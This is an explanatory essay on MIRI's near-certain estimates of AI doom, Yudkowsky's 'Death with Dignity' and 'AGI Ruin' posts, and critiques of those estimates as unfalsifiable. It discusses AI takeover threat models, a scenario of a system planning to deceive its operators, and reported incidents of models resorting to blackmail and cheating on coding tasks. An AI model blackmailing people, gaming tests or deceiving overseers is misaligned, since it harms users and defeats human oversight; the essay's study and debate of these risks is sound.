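# Near-certain doom estimates, the "Death with Dignity" post, and machine learning researchers' engagement with alignment

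## MIRI, its probability estimates and the researchers who heard them

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, whose leaders argue that AI systems more capable than humans would very probably kill everyone. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, have both put the odds above 95 percent, and in April 2022 Yudkowsky published a post proposing that humanity aim to "die with dignity". People disagree about how such pessimism affects machine learning (ML) researchers, meaning people who work professionally on machine learning but not mainly on AI safety. These researchers may see it as fatalism that no evidence could change, or as sincere, or they may conclude that the problem is hopeless and work on something else. No known study has shown the post or the numbers to ML researchers and measured their response, so the evidence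 is indirect, and interpreting it requires knowing who gave which number, when, and about what.

Alignment, the field those researchers might join or avoid, studies how to make AI systems reliably pursue what people intend. *DoomsdAI*, DT Next's reprint of a September 2025 New York Times profile, gives Yudkowsky's main reasons for expecting failure. He holds that intelligence and benevolence are separate traits, so a system does not become kinder as it becomes smarter. He also holds that a powerful system could adopt strategies that end up harming people, whatever its goal. And he expects that AI capabilities could jump suddenly to superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans at everything. In his view, present methods make matters worse. Companies train their models on vast amounts of text, and nobody knows exactly how the resulting numbers produce a model's behaviour.

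### MIRI's history

Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence brings greater morality. He then decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the organisation turned to alignment, according to its chief executive's *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly built communities concerned with rationality and with existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster). It then did theoretical research on the foundations of intelligent agents, and in 2017 it began a more engineering-heavy programme. In December 2020 Soares wrote that this programme had "largely failed". When the post on dying with dignity appeared sixteen months later, people at MIRI had already lost hope in their main line of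 research. MIRI has since put policy and public communication ahead of technical work.

Yudkowsky left school after eighth grade and taught himself computer science, so he has none of the credentials by which academic ML researchers usually judge each other. But he does have influence in the industry. According to the profile that DT Next reprinted, he introduced the founders of DeepMind to their first major investor in 2010, and Sam Altman called him "critical in the decision to start OpenAI". The profile's reporter routinely meets employees of leading AI companies who say, a little sheepishly, that Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction inspired their choice of career. A researcher at one of those companies could easily have picked up his views from a colleague. But this is one reporter's impression of a few firms, and it doesn't show what a professor of computer vision, for example, had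 heard.

### Why established ML researchers matter to alignment

Much alignment research consists of training models, running experiments on them and working out what went wrong, which ML researchers already know how to do. A professor who takes up the subject usually brings students along. ML researchers also review the papers that alignment researchers submit to large conferences, and they sit on hiring committees. Inside companies, senior researchers influence how much computing power and time a safety team gets. A low opinion of alignment research harms the field in all of these places, and Field (2025) writes in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that it often meets with scepticism even among experts.

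For this reason, MIRI directed its outreach at technical audiences for most of its history, hoping to reach people who might do the relevant work. When it shifted towards policymakers and the public, a colleague, Lisa Thiergart, recorded her dissent in a footnote to the 2024 update. She expected more from persuading decision makers in the laboratories and building a research consensus on the risks than from regulation within the next one to three years. Even when addressing the public, MIRI relies on the standing of ML researchers. *The Problem* (2024), which Yudkowsky and Soares co-wrote to introduce the institute's position, points out that the three most cited living AI scientists, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, signed a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

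### What Yudkowsky and Soares have said

Such an estimate is usually called a p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. According to Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, the term started in the late 2000s as an inside joke among rationalists, the online community around Yudkowsky's writing, and became widely known in 2023. That year, US Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened a forum on AI by asking attendees for their p(doom).

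In 2025, the year MIRI's leaders Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Vox's article *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They're selling a worldview* reported that Yudkowsky had put the odds of doom at 99.5 percent and that Soares had told its reporter "above 95 percent". Soares also objected to the word "risk". He said that people in a car heading for a cliff do not discuss "gravity risk"; they shout at the driver to stop. The comparison implies that disaster is nearly certain unless the driver stops, and it assumes that stopping is still possible.

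The chance of survival is ten times as high under the 95 percent estimate as under the 99.5 percent one, although the two percentages look close. The odds of doom are 19 to 1 and 199 to 1, respectively. Soares gave only a lower bound, however, and may have had a higher number in mind.

Both figures appeared in print three years after the 2022 post, so they are not evidence that ML researchers had heard a number of this size in 2022 or 2023. Yudkowsky had already made his outlook clear in words, though. In late 2021 he wrote that the situation looked "incredibly grim" and that he saw no way out through hard work alone. Lawfare describes his pessimism as stable since 2022.

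*Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reports the newest figure, from October 2026. Asked on a podcast whether there was a better than even chance that humans would be gone in ten years, Soares answered, "More than 50% that we don't have a decade at this point". He also said that he did not think the outcome was inevitable and that he was doing everything he could to stop it. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, published a month earlier, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) marked the book's anniversary "in celebration of still being alive and fighting".

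Yudkowsky dislikes trading such numbers. A LessWrong post of August 2025, *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, reproduces his objections. He argues that a useful estimate would depend on what people do, unlike a bare p(doom), and that people who give the same number may have very different pictures of how things work. He considers the number at best a rough impression of log odds (the logarithm of the ratio between the chance that something happens and the chance that it does not), and he avoids forcing his own thinking into that form. He also says that most people lack the calibration training to state such a probability meaningfully, and that the number works socially like an astrological sign. He would rather ask people for the minimum policy that they think would prevent extinction. When another user suggested that the 2022 post had started the fashion for p(doom), he replied that the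 post was about changing the log odds and "at no point tried to give an absolute number".

This is hard to reconcile with the 99.5 percent figure he gave the New York Times reporter at their first meeting. In a later conversation with the same reporter he said, "Stop making up these numbers." He most likely meant the figure as shorthand for "almost certainly", not as an estimate precise to a decimal place. An ML researcher who read the figure in a newspaper had no way of knowing that.

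### What the numbers are conditional on

The book's thesis is that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence with anything remotely like current techniques and understanding. MIRI likewise says that if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like present methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction", though it adds that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert the catastrophe. These predictions of extinction are conditional, so they leave open how likely anyone is to build superintelligence this way.

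Two people can fully agree with the book's thesis even if only one of them thinks humanity is nearly certain to die. The probability of catastrophe by this route is the probability that someone builds superintelligence with present methods, multiplied by the probability of catastrophe if they do. If both people put the second probability at 0.99, the one who thinks governments have an even chance of preventing the attempt arrives at about 0.5, and the one who sees no chance of prevention arrives at 0.99.

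Press reports tend to omit the condition. In Vox, the 99.5 percent directly follows the claim that a superintelligence would kill us all, which suggests that it is a value for *c*. The New York Times profile gives the same figure as the chance "that AI was going to kill me", with no condition. Soares's answer of October 2026 is also unconditional, and it has a deadline, so the difference between it and "above 95 percent" does not show that his view had softened. If *c* is 0.95, the chance of extinction within ten years is better than even as long as *b* for that period exceeds about 0.53.

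The conditional form also drew a reasonable objection from a commenter under the LessWrong post, who argued that techniques will have changed by the time developers build superintelligence. A number tied to present techniques could therefore greatly overstate the actual danger, and people would quote it as a forecast anyway. The strength of this objection depends on how broadly "anything like" is read. If the methods of five years from now still count as similar, the condition excludes little apart from a halt in development, and *c* is close to a forecast of what happens without one.

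Speakers outside MIRI differ just as much in what they are estimating. The table draws on the reports above, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), and Wilkins' *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved" in One Year* (2026).

| Speaker | Figure | Event | Condition or deadline | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky (MIRI) | 99.5% | AI kills the person he is talking to | None stated | DT Next, 2025 |
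| Soares (MIRI) | Above 95% | Superintelligence kills everyone | That someone builds it, by context | Vox, 2025 |
| Soares (MIRI) | More than 50% | Humanity is gone | Within ten years | Gioino, 2026 |
| Paul Christiano (OpenAI board) | "Something like a coin flip" | AI takeover | If developers take the most rapid path | Wilkins, 2026 |
| Dario Amodei (head of Anthropic) | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None stated | Axios, 2026 |
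| Evan Hubinger (alignment lead, Anthropic) | Over 10% | Human extinction | Within ten years | Axios, 2026 |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | Human extinction | None stated | Axios, 2026 |

A takeover would not necessarily kill everyone, and things can go very badly without a takeover or human extinction. The same person may also give different estimates. MIRI, for example, quotes Hinton as giving both a 10 percent chance within 20 years and a chance of "more than 50%".

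### MIRI's leaders compared with other alignment researchers

In May 2021, eleven months before the post, Rob Bensinger of MIRI asked people who worked on long-term AI risk for their estimates. He sent the survey to about 117 people at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, two university research centres and the funder Open Philanthropy, including some who had recently left OpenAI. Forty-four replied, and he published their answers as *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*.

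Bensinger asked how likely it is that the future will be drastically less valuable than it could have been, first because humanity did not do enough technical safety research, and second because AI systems do not do what the people deploying them intended. The first question compared humanity's actual research with an enormous effort, such as ten thousand top researchers working for two hundred years. The median answers were 20 and 30 percent, and the means were about 30 and 40 percent. Individual answers ranged from about 2 percent on both questions to 98 and 96 percent.

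So some of these specialists held views like Yudkowsky's, but such views were far from typical. Their answers are only loosely comparable with his 99.5 percent. The survey questions covered a broader outcome than extinction, which would raise the estimates. A pleasant future that fell far short of its potential might count, and at least one respondent found the wording ambiguous on this point. The questions also did not assume that anyone would build superintelligence, which would lower the estimates.

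In 2017 Bensinger predicted that at least 80 percent of safety researchers at five leading organisations would give more than a 10 percent chance to a claim close to his first question. Of the 19 respondents who fitted that description, 11 did, or 58 percent. The sample is small, so the shortfall may be partly chance, but it is at least a hint that people at MIRI overestimated how common pessimism was.

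The survey does not show whether MIRI's staff and leaders held different views, because only five respondents gave MIRI as their affiliation and Bensinger published no average for them. Other material suggests that views within MIRI varied. The 2024 update notes that people there have different levels of hope for alignment research, and a comment beneath it describes some of them as "much more optimistic than Nate". None of this shows what ML researchers in general believed, because Bensinger sent his questions only to people already working on the problem.

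### Three senses of engagement

"Engagement" with alignment can mean taking the arguments seriously, supporting other people's safety work, or doing alignment research oneself. A researcher can do any one of these without the others, and a message that encourages one may discourage another.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers is a recent example of someone who supports AI safety work without much conviction about the risk. In 2026 he joined the scientific advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) he explains that he was less concerned than its founder, Jacob Tsimerman, and did not really know how worried he ought to be. He wanted as many people as possible to think about the question because the stakes were so high. Just after receiving a Fields Medal, Tsimerman had announced that he was giving up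 mathematical research to work on AI safety. Neither man is an ML researcher, so their cases show only that people can support safety work with either level of concern.

Full agreement with MIRI could even keep a person out of alignment research. According to a footnote in the 2024 update, Yudkowsky and Soares both believe that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its present level of cognitive ability, and should first find ways to make people smarter. An ML researcher they fully persuaded might campaign for a halt and never write an alignment paper. A researcher who dismisses talk of extinction might still work on alignment, because commercial models also need to follow instructions.

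Each sense requires different evidence. Opinion surveys can show whether researchers take the arguments seriously. Funding decisions, hiring decisions and signatures on public statements are better signs of support, and publications and career moves show who does the work. The number of alignment papers could have risen after April 2022 even if established researchers were put off, because newcomers could have written most of them.

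## What the "Death with Dignity" post says

Yudkowsky published *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy* on April 1, 2022, on LessWrong, the forum he founded in 2009. In a two-sentence summary at the top, he writes that humanity obviously isn't going to solve alignment "or even try very hard" and that, "since survival is unattainable", people should turn to helping humanity die with slightly more dignity. He then explains why he expects everyone's research to fail, including his own institute's. Later in the post he argues for carrying on, although the summary alone could reasonably be read as giving up.

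### Why he expected existing research to fail

Yudkowsky writes that MIRI had not solved alignment but at least knew it hadn't. He then discusses two researchers outside MIRI. He calls Paul Christiano's schemes "incredibly complicated" and says they have no chance of working before DeepMind ends the world. He makes this claim in one sentence and gives no reasons, so a reader who thought well of Christiano's work would have had no argument to check.

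Yudkowsky writes that, at its current pace, Chris Olah's work on understanding what happens inside neural networks will at best let somebody at DeepMind give a highly speculative warning that a system in training might be planning to deceive its operators. In the scenario he imagines, management asks what to do about the warning. Whoever raised it has no answer, because a person can see that a system may be planning to kill them without knowing how to build one that won't. Management keeps the project going on the grounds that the system's intention is uncertain, that competitors are close behind, and that if the gloomy prophecies are true, nobody can do anything anyway, and before long the warning signal disappears.

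The managers' last excuse is fatalism, the belief that the outcome is fixed whatever anyone does. Yudkowsky presents it as one of the ways the world ends, but he doesn't think better managers would be enough to save it. If DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, he expects Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world about a year later.

Yudkowsky had been kinder to Christiano and Olah in a group chat that MIRI published in November 2021. He called Christiano's ideas wrong but said that with ten more people like Christiano "something might go right", and he described Olah as exceptional for doing work that could lead to anything important at all. A machine learning researcher who read only the April post would have thought Yudkowsky had less respect for people doing technical work than the chat suggests.

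### What he means by dignity

Yudkowsky says it is hard to stay motivated when doubling the chance of survival only takes it "from 0% to 0%". He therefore suggests caring about dignity, which people can obtain. He writes that humanity dies with more dignity if somebody warned the managers and they went ahead for reasonable-sounding reasons than if nobody had tried to produce a warning. His main example of work that adds dignity is Olah's research, although he considers it insufficient. He defends MIRI's record in the same way, arguing that somebody had to make a serious attempt at alignment in case it turned out to be easy.

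He then admits to a "real subtext". He says his understanding of AI is bound to be wrong somewhere, and an error might happen to make the problem easier. Only people who had studied the dangers and prepared for them could take advantage of that. So if humanity gets on course to die with enough dignity, it might not die at all. He grants this "in principle" but tells readers not to get their hopes up, because surprises more often make a hard problem harder.

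A sympathetic summary, *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, describes the proposal as a change of goal. Someone who cares about survival but sees no decent chance of it may stop trying. Believing that the chances are better than they are is one remedy, but the false belief spreads into other beliefs and leads to bad decisions. Yudkowsky would rather keep the pessimistic belief and replace the goal "humanity survives" with "my actions raise the log odds that humanity survives". Anyone can make some progress towards this new goal, whereas the old one is all-or-nothing. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* agrees with maximising the log odds but calls the "dignity" framing "demotivating and depressing".

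### How the log-odds measure works

Yudkowsky measures dignity "over humanity's log odds of survival" and counts it in bits, so the logarithm has base 2. If the probability of survival is *p*, the odds are *p* / (1 − *p*) and the log odds are log₂(*p* / (1 − *p*)), so adding one bit doubles the odds.

Suppose a research programme raises the chance of survival from 1 to 2 percent. The odds go from 1/99 to 2/98, which multiplies them by about 2.02, a gain of about 1.01 bits. The same gain in bits would raise a 50 percent chance to about 67 percent. The two improvements are equal in bits, although the first adds one percentage point and the second adds about 17. The table shows the effect of exactly one bit from several starting points.

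| Chance of survival before | After one bit | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 1% | 2.0% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 |
| 99% | 99.5% | 0.5 |

Bits also add up across projects. If the probability of doom is 99.5 percent, as Yudkowsky later estimated, reaching even odds takes about 7.6 bits. Eight separate projects that each doubled the odds of survival would make survival slightly more likely than not.

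When Yudkowsky writes that a project can double humanity's chances from 0 percent to 0 percent and thereby add one bit, he must mean a small positive number that rounds to zero, because doubling exactly zero gives zero. His earlier essay *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities* explains the advantages of thinking in odds and log odds. In log odds, a probability of zero is minus infinity, which no finite number of bits can reach. He doesn't say how small the number is. Bensinger, who ran the 2021 survey, wrote in the comments that the figure was obviously not literal and that he would be "shocked beyond shocked" if Yudkowsky's probability of success were as low as one in a billion.

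The joke has a precursor in MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a fictional dialogue in which an investor asks a security expert to help a careless company building trading drones. The expert puts the odds against success at 1,000,000 to 1. Tactful advice might improve them fivefold, to 200,000 to 1, but to one decimal place the chance of success would still go from 0.0% to 0.0%. The expert concludes that people sometimes have to give up on what they can't save. In the April post, Yudkowsky draws the opposite conclusion from the same arithmetic, presumably because an investor can back another company and humanity has no such alternative. A machine learning researcher deciding what to work on is in some ways more like the investor.

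The measure can help people who disagree about the danger agree on the value of a piece of research. If an optimist who puts the chance of survival at 80 percent and a pessimist who puts it at 1 percent both think a result doubles the odds, the optimist's estimate rises to about 89 percent and the pessimist's to about 2 percent, but both would credit the result with one bit. Several commenters liked the measure for this reason, including one who disagreed with most of the post's factual claims. An ML researcher could reject Yudkowsky's estimate and still use his way of comparing projects.

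Another commenter pointed out that maximising expected log odds can lead to bad choices. For example, a gamble might offer an even chance of leaving the probability of survival at 0.1 percent or 1 percent. The average is 0.55 percent, which is better than a certain 0.5 percent. But the average of the two log odds corresponds to only about 0.32 percent, so someone maximising log odds would turn the gamble down and accept a slightly lower chance of survival. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the ultimate aim is to maximise the plain probability of survival. He recommends maximising log odds in the short term, while the chances are very low and further opportunities will come, much as a gambler who expects many more bets stakes only part of the bankroll on each. On this account, dignity is a rule of thumb for staying useful.

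### The questions and answers

In more than half of the post, Yudkowsky answers questions from an imaginary reader. The reader first asks whether dying with dignity means accepting death and not fighting a hopeless battle. "Don't be ridiculous", he replies. "How would that increase the log odds of Earth's survival?" This reply is the clearest evidence that he wanted people to keep trying. In the same answer, however, he says that he is "taking some time partways off" and trying a little less hard, which a reader looking for signs that he had quit could take as one. He had worked himself to exhaustion when survival seemed closer to 50 percent, where each added bit of log odds raises the probability of survival most.

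He also said little about what others should do. When a commenter asked for advice on entering the field so late, he answered that he had none and that it wasn't clear to him what would make a difference.

Yudkowsky's longest warning about research concerns plans that depend on a convenient assumption. The imaginary reader proposes acting as if a clever scheme will work, since everyone dies otherwise. Yudkowsky objects that people who reason like this rarely stop at one assumption. Each time they meet an unpleasant fact, they assume it away on the same grounds. Three independent assumptions, each with a 10 percent chance of being true, leave a one in a thousand chance that the plan applies to the real world. He also thinks that schemes in a new and hostile field fail far more often than their inventors expect. If an inventor sees a 40 percent chance of success, Yudkowsky puts the real chance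 at zero. The scheme also takes resources from people who are preparing for the situation as it is.

Yudkowsky also rules out desperate and dishonest acts. His example is robbing a bank to help the poor. Some people weighing the consequences automatically include the damage to trust and to the reputation of the cause. He tells those who count only the money handed out to stop calculating and rely on their ordinary sense of right and wrong. He argues that no extreme unethical act would really save the world, so committing one would gain nothing. He writes, "My ethics aren't for sale at the price point of failure". He also rejects comforting lies, because nobody has reason to believe people who lie for a good cause, so they can't coordinate when an opportunity comes.

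Two of the answers are about how pessimism affects other people. Asked whether to run through the streets wailing of doom, he says no, because it would associate the belief with people who can't control their emotions, which would be harmful if hope appeared. So he had considered that visible despair might discredit the argument, but he decided to speak plainly anyway. He writes that he had tried for some time not to panic people, and that this hadn't worked any better than his other efforts.

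### The title, the date and the joke

The last question is whether the post is an April Fool's joke. Yudkowsky answers "Why, of course!" and then calls it a preview of what he might need to say if matters got that desperate. The imaginary reader is relieved, then confused, and asks which account to believe. Yudkowsky tells him to find out what is true. The ambiguity was deliberate, since Yudkowsky introduces the exchange by saying that one should offer an "easy line of retreat" to people who might react badly.

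Bensinger explained in a comment, which Yudkowsky and Soares both endorsed, that the jokes were the title and the answer to the last question. He wrote that the title was funny because neither a high probability of doom nor a way of motivating oneself is a strategy. The rest of the post, he said, honestly stated Yudkowsky's views in his usual colloquial style and was not a preview of something he might say later. Yudkowsky's earlier use of the phrase supports this account. In the chat published the previous November, he had said that preparing for an unexpected piece of good news probably looked like "trying to die with more dignity".

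Bensinger then marked several readings of the title true or false. He said that much of MIRI's research leadership did think humanity's chances were very low and made decisions accordingly. He denied that MIRI had given up, that it required its researchers to think in terms of dying with dignity, that it would refuse to become more optimistic if things improved, or that all its researchers put the chance of success below 5 percent. The five MIRI researchers in his survey had given probabilities of 66, 70, 70, 96 and 98 percent on one of its questions about the loss of most of the future's value.

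He added that such gloom was not new at MIRI. In 2014, Soares reportedly gave only a 5 percent chance of sufficient safeguards. His estimate of humanity's chances rose into double digits after a conference in Puerto Rico, where cooperation between important figures impressed him. It fell again as the political situation worsened and he lost confidence in some of those people.

A commenter objected that the last answer broke the post's own rule against lying, because Yudkowsky claimed to be joking about things he believed. Someone replied that a false statement isn't a lie if everybody knows it's false. The commenter doubted that even 90 percent of readers knew he wasn't joking, and the confusion in the thread suggests the doubt was reasonable.

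### How readers understood it

One newcomer asked whether AI was certain to destroy the planet, and why everyone on the site agreed. Another reader took Yudkowsky to mean that alignment had literally no chance, and concluded that people should turn to government policy instead. Others asked repeatedly whether "Death With Dignity" was now MIRI's policy. Even people familiar with Yudkowsky's writing couldn't tell whether "0%" meant one in a thousand or one in a hundred million. One participant, who had a long exchange with Bensinger, reported that at least a few people in every part of the alignment field no longer understood what MIRI was doing.

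The misunderstanding also reached the press. TIME's (2023) profile of Yudkowsky reported that he had "admitted defeat", that MIRI was changing its mission, and that he put the chances of human survival at 0 percent. As evidence that this was not a joke, the magazine noted that MIRI doesn't match its employees' retirement contributions, which a spokesperson attributed to MIRI's expectations about AI. TIME was right that the pessimism was sincere, but Bensinger had explained that the change of mission was a joke, in a comment thread that few people outside LessWrong would have read.

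These readers' mistake is understandable, since the summary says that survival is unattainable and the definition of dignity comes well into the post. The title adds to the confusion because "death with dignity" usually refers to terminally ill people choosing how to die once treatment can't save them. Yudkowsky uses the phrase in almost the opposite sense, to mean continuing to work for humanity's survival even though that work will probably fail.

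An ML researcher who saw only the title would probably have concluded that an institute devoted to alignment had officially given up or, if they noticed the date, that it was making a tasteless joke. Either way, they would have missed the request for continued effort. This is an inference from the wording and from other people's mistakes. The commenters were mostly people who already followed LessWrong, and nobody counted how many ML researchers saw the title or read on.

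### "AGI Ruin", the sequel

The April post contains little of the technical case for pessimism. *AGI ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), published nine weeks later on June 5, presents that case as a list of 43 "lethalities". These are reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities at or above the human level, will kill everyone. Yudkowsky explains that he had failed several times to organise the material well, and that publishing a poor list seemed "marginally more dignified" than publishing nothing.

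He begins by saying that he would accept a powerful AGI that did its job with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks alignment is possible in principle, and that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. For ML readers, he compares the missing knowledge to the switch from sigmoids to ReLUs. Researchers built neural networks with sigmoids, a fragile kind of mathematical function, for decades before they adopted the ReLU, which is much simpler and works far better. He worries that humanity will have to make its first attempt at alignment with the equivalent of sigmoids.

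*AGI Ruin* begins with a group of points about why that attempt matters so much. Engineers normally learn from failure, but if a sufficiently powerful system fails, nobody survives to learn from it. Waiting doesn't remove the problem, because better computing power and algorithms eventually let less careful groups build such a system too. The second and longest group covers current training methods. Developers can only train a system safely while it is too weak to do much harm, so its good behaviour has to carry over to situations unlike any in its training. They can reward what it does, but have no general way to give it particular aims or to check which aims it has acquired.

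Yudkowsky also restates his doubts about research like Olah's. He writes that if DeepMind saw that a system was planning to kill people and refused to run it, humanity would still die when another laboratory went ahead two years later, but with more dignity.

The last group concerns the people working on the problem, and an ML researcher would have found it much less encouraging than the April post. Yudkowsky writes that most people in AI safety choose problems on which they can appear to succeed, and that a billion dollars of extra funding would produce mostly noise. He doubts that distinguished scientists from other fields would do great alignment work if paid to switch, although he concedes that very talented, genuinely interested people in their twenties have a better chance than most. He even finds it hard to expect real progress from anyone who needed a persuasive argument to notice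 the problem, which describes nearly every established researcher such a list could win over.

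## The case that near-certainty reads as unfalsifiable fatalism

Critics of near-certain doom estimates often call them unfalsifiable, but they use the word for several different complaints, and answering one may not answer the others. Some mean that no observation made before the predicted event could count against the estimate. Others mean that the number isn't based on a calculation, that the people who hold it treat every new fact as confirmation, or that the forecaster has been badly wrong before.

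The charge of unfalsifiability matters to ML researchers because it can make a high probability look like fatalism. Someone who gives disaster a 99 percent chance can still believe effort matters, as Yudkowsky does. But ML researchers contribute mostly by running experiments, and if no experimental result could lower the 99 percent, they might as well treat the outcome as fixed. A handful of critics have made this case in print, and none measured how many ML researchers agree.

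### Testing the prediction before the event

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this complaint at length. They have a stake in the answer, because they founded the AI company Mechanize and, as they note at the start, critics accuse their work of endangering the world. They think it would be unreasonable to demand a live example of a hostile superintelligence, but they want a theory that also predicts something about weaker systems. A theory with "no testable predictions about earlier systems", they write, is "functionally unfalsifiable".

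They found little of this kind in the book. Its main chapter on misalignment has a dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an imaginary company training an AI called Mink. By their count, it has effectively no empirical research showing that present methods produce alien motives. They also reject the book's comparison of training to biological evolution, one of several technical disputes about how deep learning generalises.

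One of MIRI's replies is that its claim is conditional on somebody building superintelligence. This is a good answer to the charge of fatalism, because the outcome then depends on what people choose to do. But it doesn't make the claim easier to test, because the only direct test would be to build superintelligence, which MIRI wants governments to prevent.

MIRI also replies that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it. Yudkowsky has long illustrated this with chess. An amateur facing a champion can't predict the champion's moves, since anyone who could would play equally well, but can safely predict losing. The example shows that such forecasts are possible, but the amateur's confidence is based on thousands of earlier games between strong and weak players, and humanity has never faced a superintelligence.

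A LessWrong user defended the pessimists differently, with a story about people arguing over whether a fire will kill a dog. The pessimists' predictions can be tested against those of anyone who says the fire will die down, but not against those of someone who agrees that it will grow and thinks the dog will somehow survive. In the same way, people who feared AGI made predictions that could be tested against those of people who thought it impossible in their lifetimes or expected passive tools. But if an optimist also expects powerful, goal-directed AGI, the two forecasts differ only at the very end. The user concluded that the optimist's forecast is just as untestable as the pessimist's.

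Another user objected that this isn't what the word normally means, because a theory that allows the sky to be any colour is worse than one that says it is green. The symmetry argument works against someone who is sure all will be well, but it is less effective against a researcher who puts the risk at 20 percent and admits to not knowing, since 99 percent is a much stronger claim and needs more support.

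A deadline makes a forecast of doom easier to test, though less than one might expect. Soares said in October 2026 that humanity more likely than not has less than a decade left, so survival until late 2036 would count against his view. Suppose the chance of extinction in that period is 50 percent on his view and 2 percent on a rival view. Survival is then about twice as likely on the rival view (98 percent against 50 percent), so someone who began undecided between the two would, after ten years, favour the rival by about two to one.

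### Where the number comes from

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, ask how a forecaster could justify such a number to a sceptic. One way is to count similar past events, known as a reference class. Insurers, for example, estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of comparable drivers. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes for AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these bears on whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or keep control of it. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, points out that a projection from deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but that projection would describe present systems, and people are worried about future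 ones.

A forecaster can also calculate a probability from a reliable model. Astronomers can do this for asteroids, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to how often large ones occur. The danger from AI depends on technical progress and on governments, and nobody has a comparable model of either. Forecasters are left with personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers".

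Their main evidence is a forecasting tournament held in late 2022. Participants spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the middle half of the experts gave estimates from 0.25 to 12 percent. The median among forecasters with strong records on other subjects was 0.38 percent. These results make MIRI's figures look extreme, but they can't show which group was right, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't trust any of the numbers.

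They don't think a forecaster's good record on other questions is a reason to trust their estimate of doom. In their thought experiment, one forecaster knows and reports the true probability of every event, while another also knows it but never gives a figure below 1 percent. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the first forecaster had the better score. A forecaster could therefore greatly exaggerate rare dangers without being detected.

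The logarithmic scoring rule penalizes a forecaster about 7.6 bits for assigning 99.5 percent to an event that does not happen, compared with one bit for assigning 50 percent. Misplaced near-certainty would therefore show up quickly over a series of comparable questions. Human extinction is not part of any such series, so Yudkowsky's 99.5 percent estimate cannot be tested this way.

MIRI partly concedes the point about derivation, since Yudkowsky dislikes p(doom). He rests his case on the arguments in *AGI Ruin*, which could produce a figure like his without any single extreme assumption. Suppose people must overcome ten obstacles to alignment and have a 65 percent chance with each. Their chance of overcoming all ten is about 1.3 percent (0.65 to the tenth power) if the obstacles are independent, but 65 percent if one insight would remove them all. The result therefore depends mostly on how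 far the obstacles share a cause, which *AGI Ruin* does not estimate.

The missing derivation doesn't make the danger small, either. It undermines an estimate of 0.1 percent as much as one of 99.5 percent, and Narayanan and Kapoor object only to using these forecasts in public policy. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, agrees that little empirical evidence supports the forecasts, which he considers fortunate. He allows that expert guesses may be the best evidence available, and he recommends ways of handling uncertainty that don't require a probability. An ML researcher who finds the number worthless still has to decide what to think about the risk.

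### Whether any evidence would count against it

The most damaging complaint for a scientific audience is that MIRI's leaders count bad behaviour by AI systems as evidence for their theory and discount good behaviour. The online appendix to their book lists incidents that they say fit their theory of "alien drives", such as Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail, Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheating on coding tasks, and Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues answer that these failings are rare and recognisably human. They add that millions of people use AI every day in situations its developers never trained it for, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone.

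Yudkowsky and Soares consider this friendly behaviour weak evidence. Companies trained the models to sound friendly, they argue, so a model would sound friendly whatever its real aims were. The Mechanize founders reply with the analogy of a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office. The coworker could have many motives, including a plot to poison everyone, but nobody takes that plot seriously without specific evidence.

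It can be reasonable to treat bad behaviour as stronger evidence than good behaviour. Suppose a test finds scheming in 30 percent of models if alignment is hard and in 10 percent if it is easy. A positive result is three times as likely if alignment is hard, so it raises a 99 percent belief that alignment is hard to about 99.7 percent. A negative result has a probability of 70 percent if alignment is hard and 90 percent if it is easy, so it lowers the belief only to about 98.7 percent. But anyone who would become more worried on finding scheming must become at least slightly less worried on not finding it.

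Yudkowsky and Soares follow this rule in the passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, where they call an AI's friendly assurances "just not very much evidence" rather than none. But many small pieces of evidence can add up, and a reader would reasonably want to know how much several years of mostly cooperative chatbots have changed their view.

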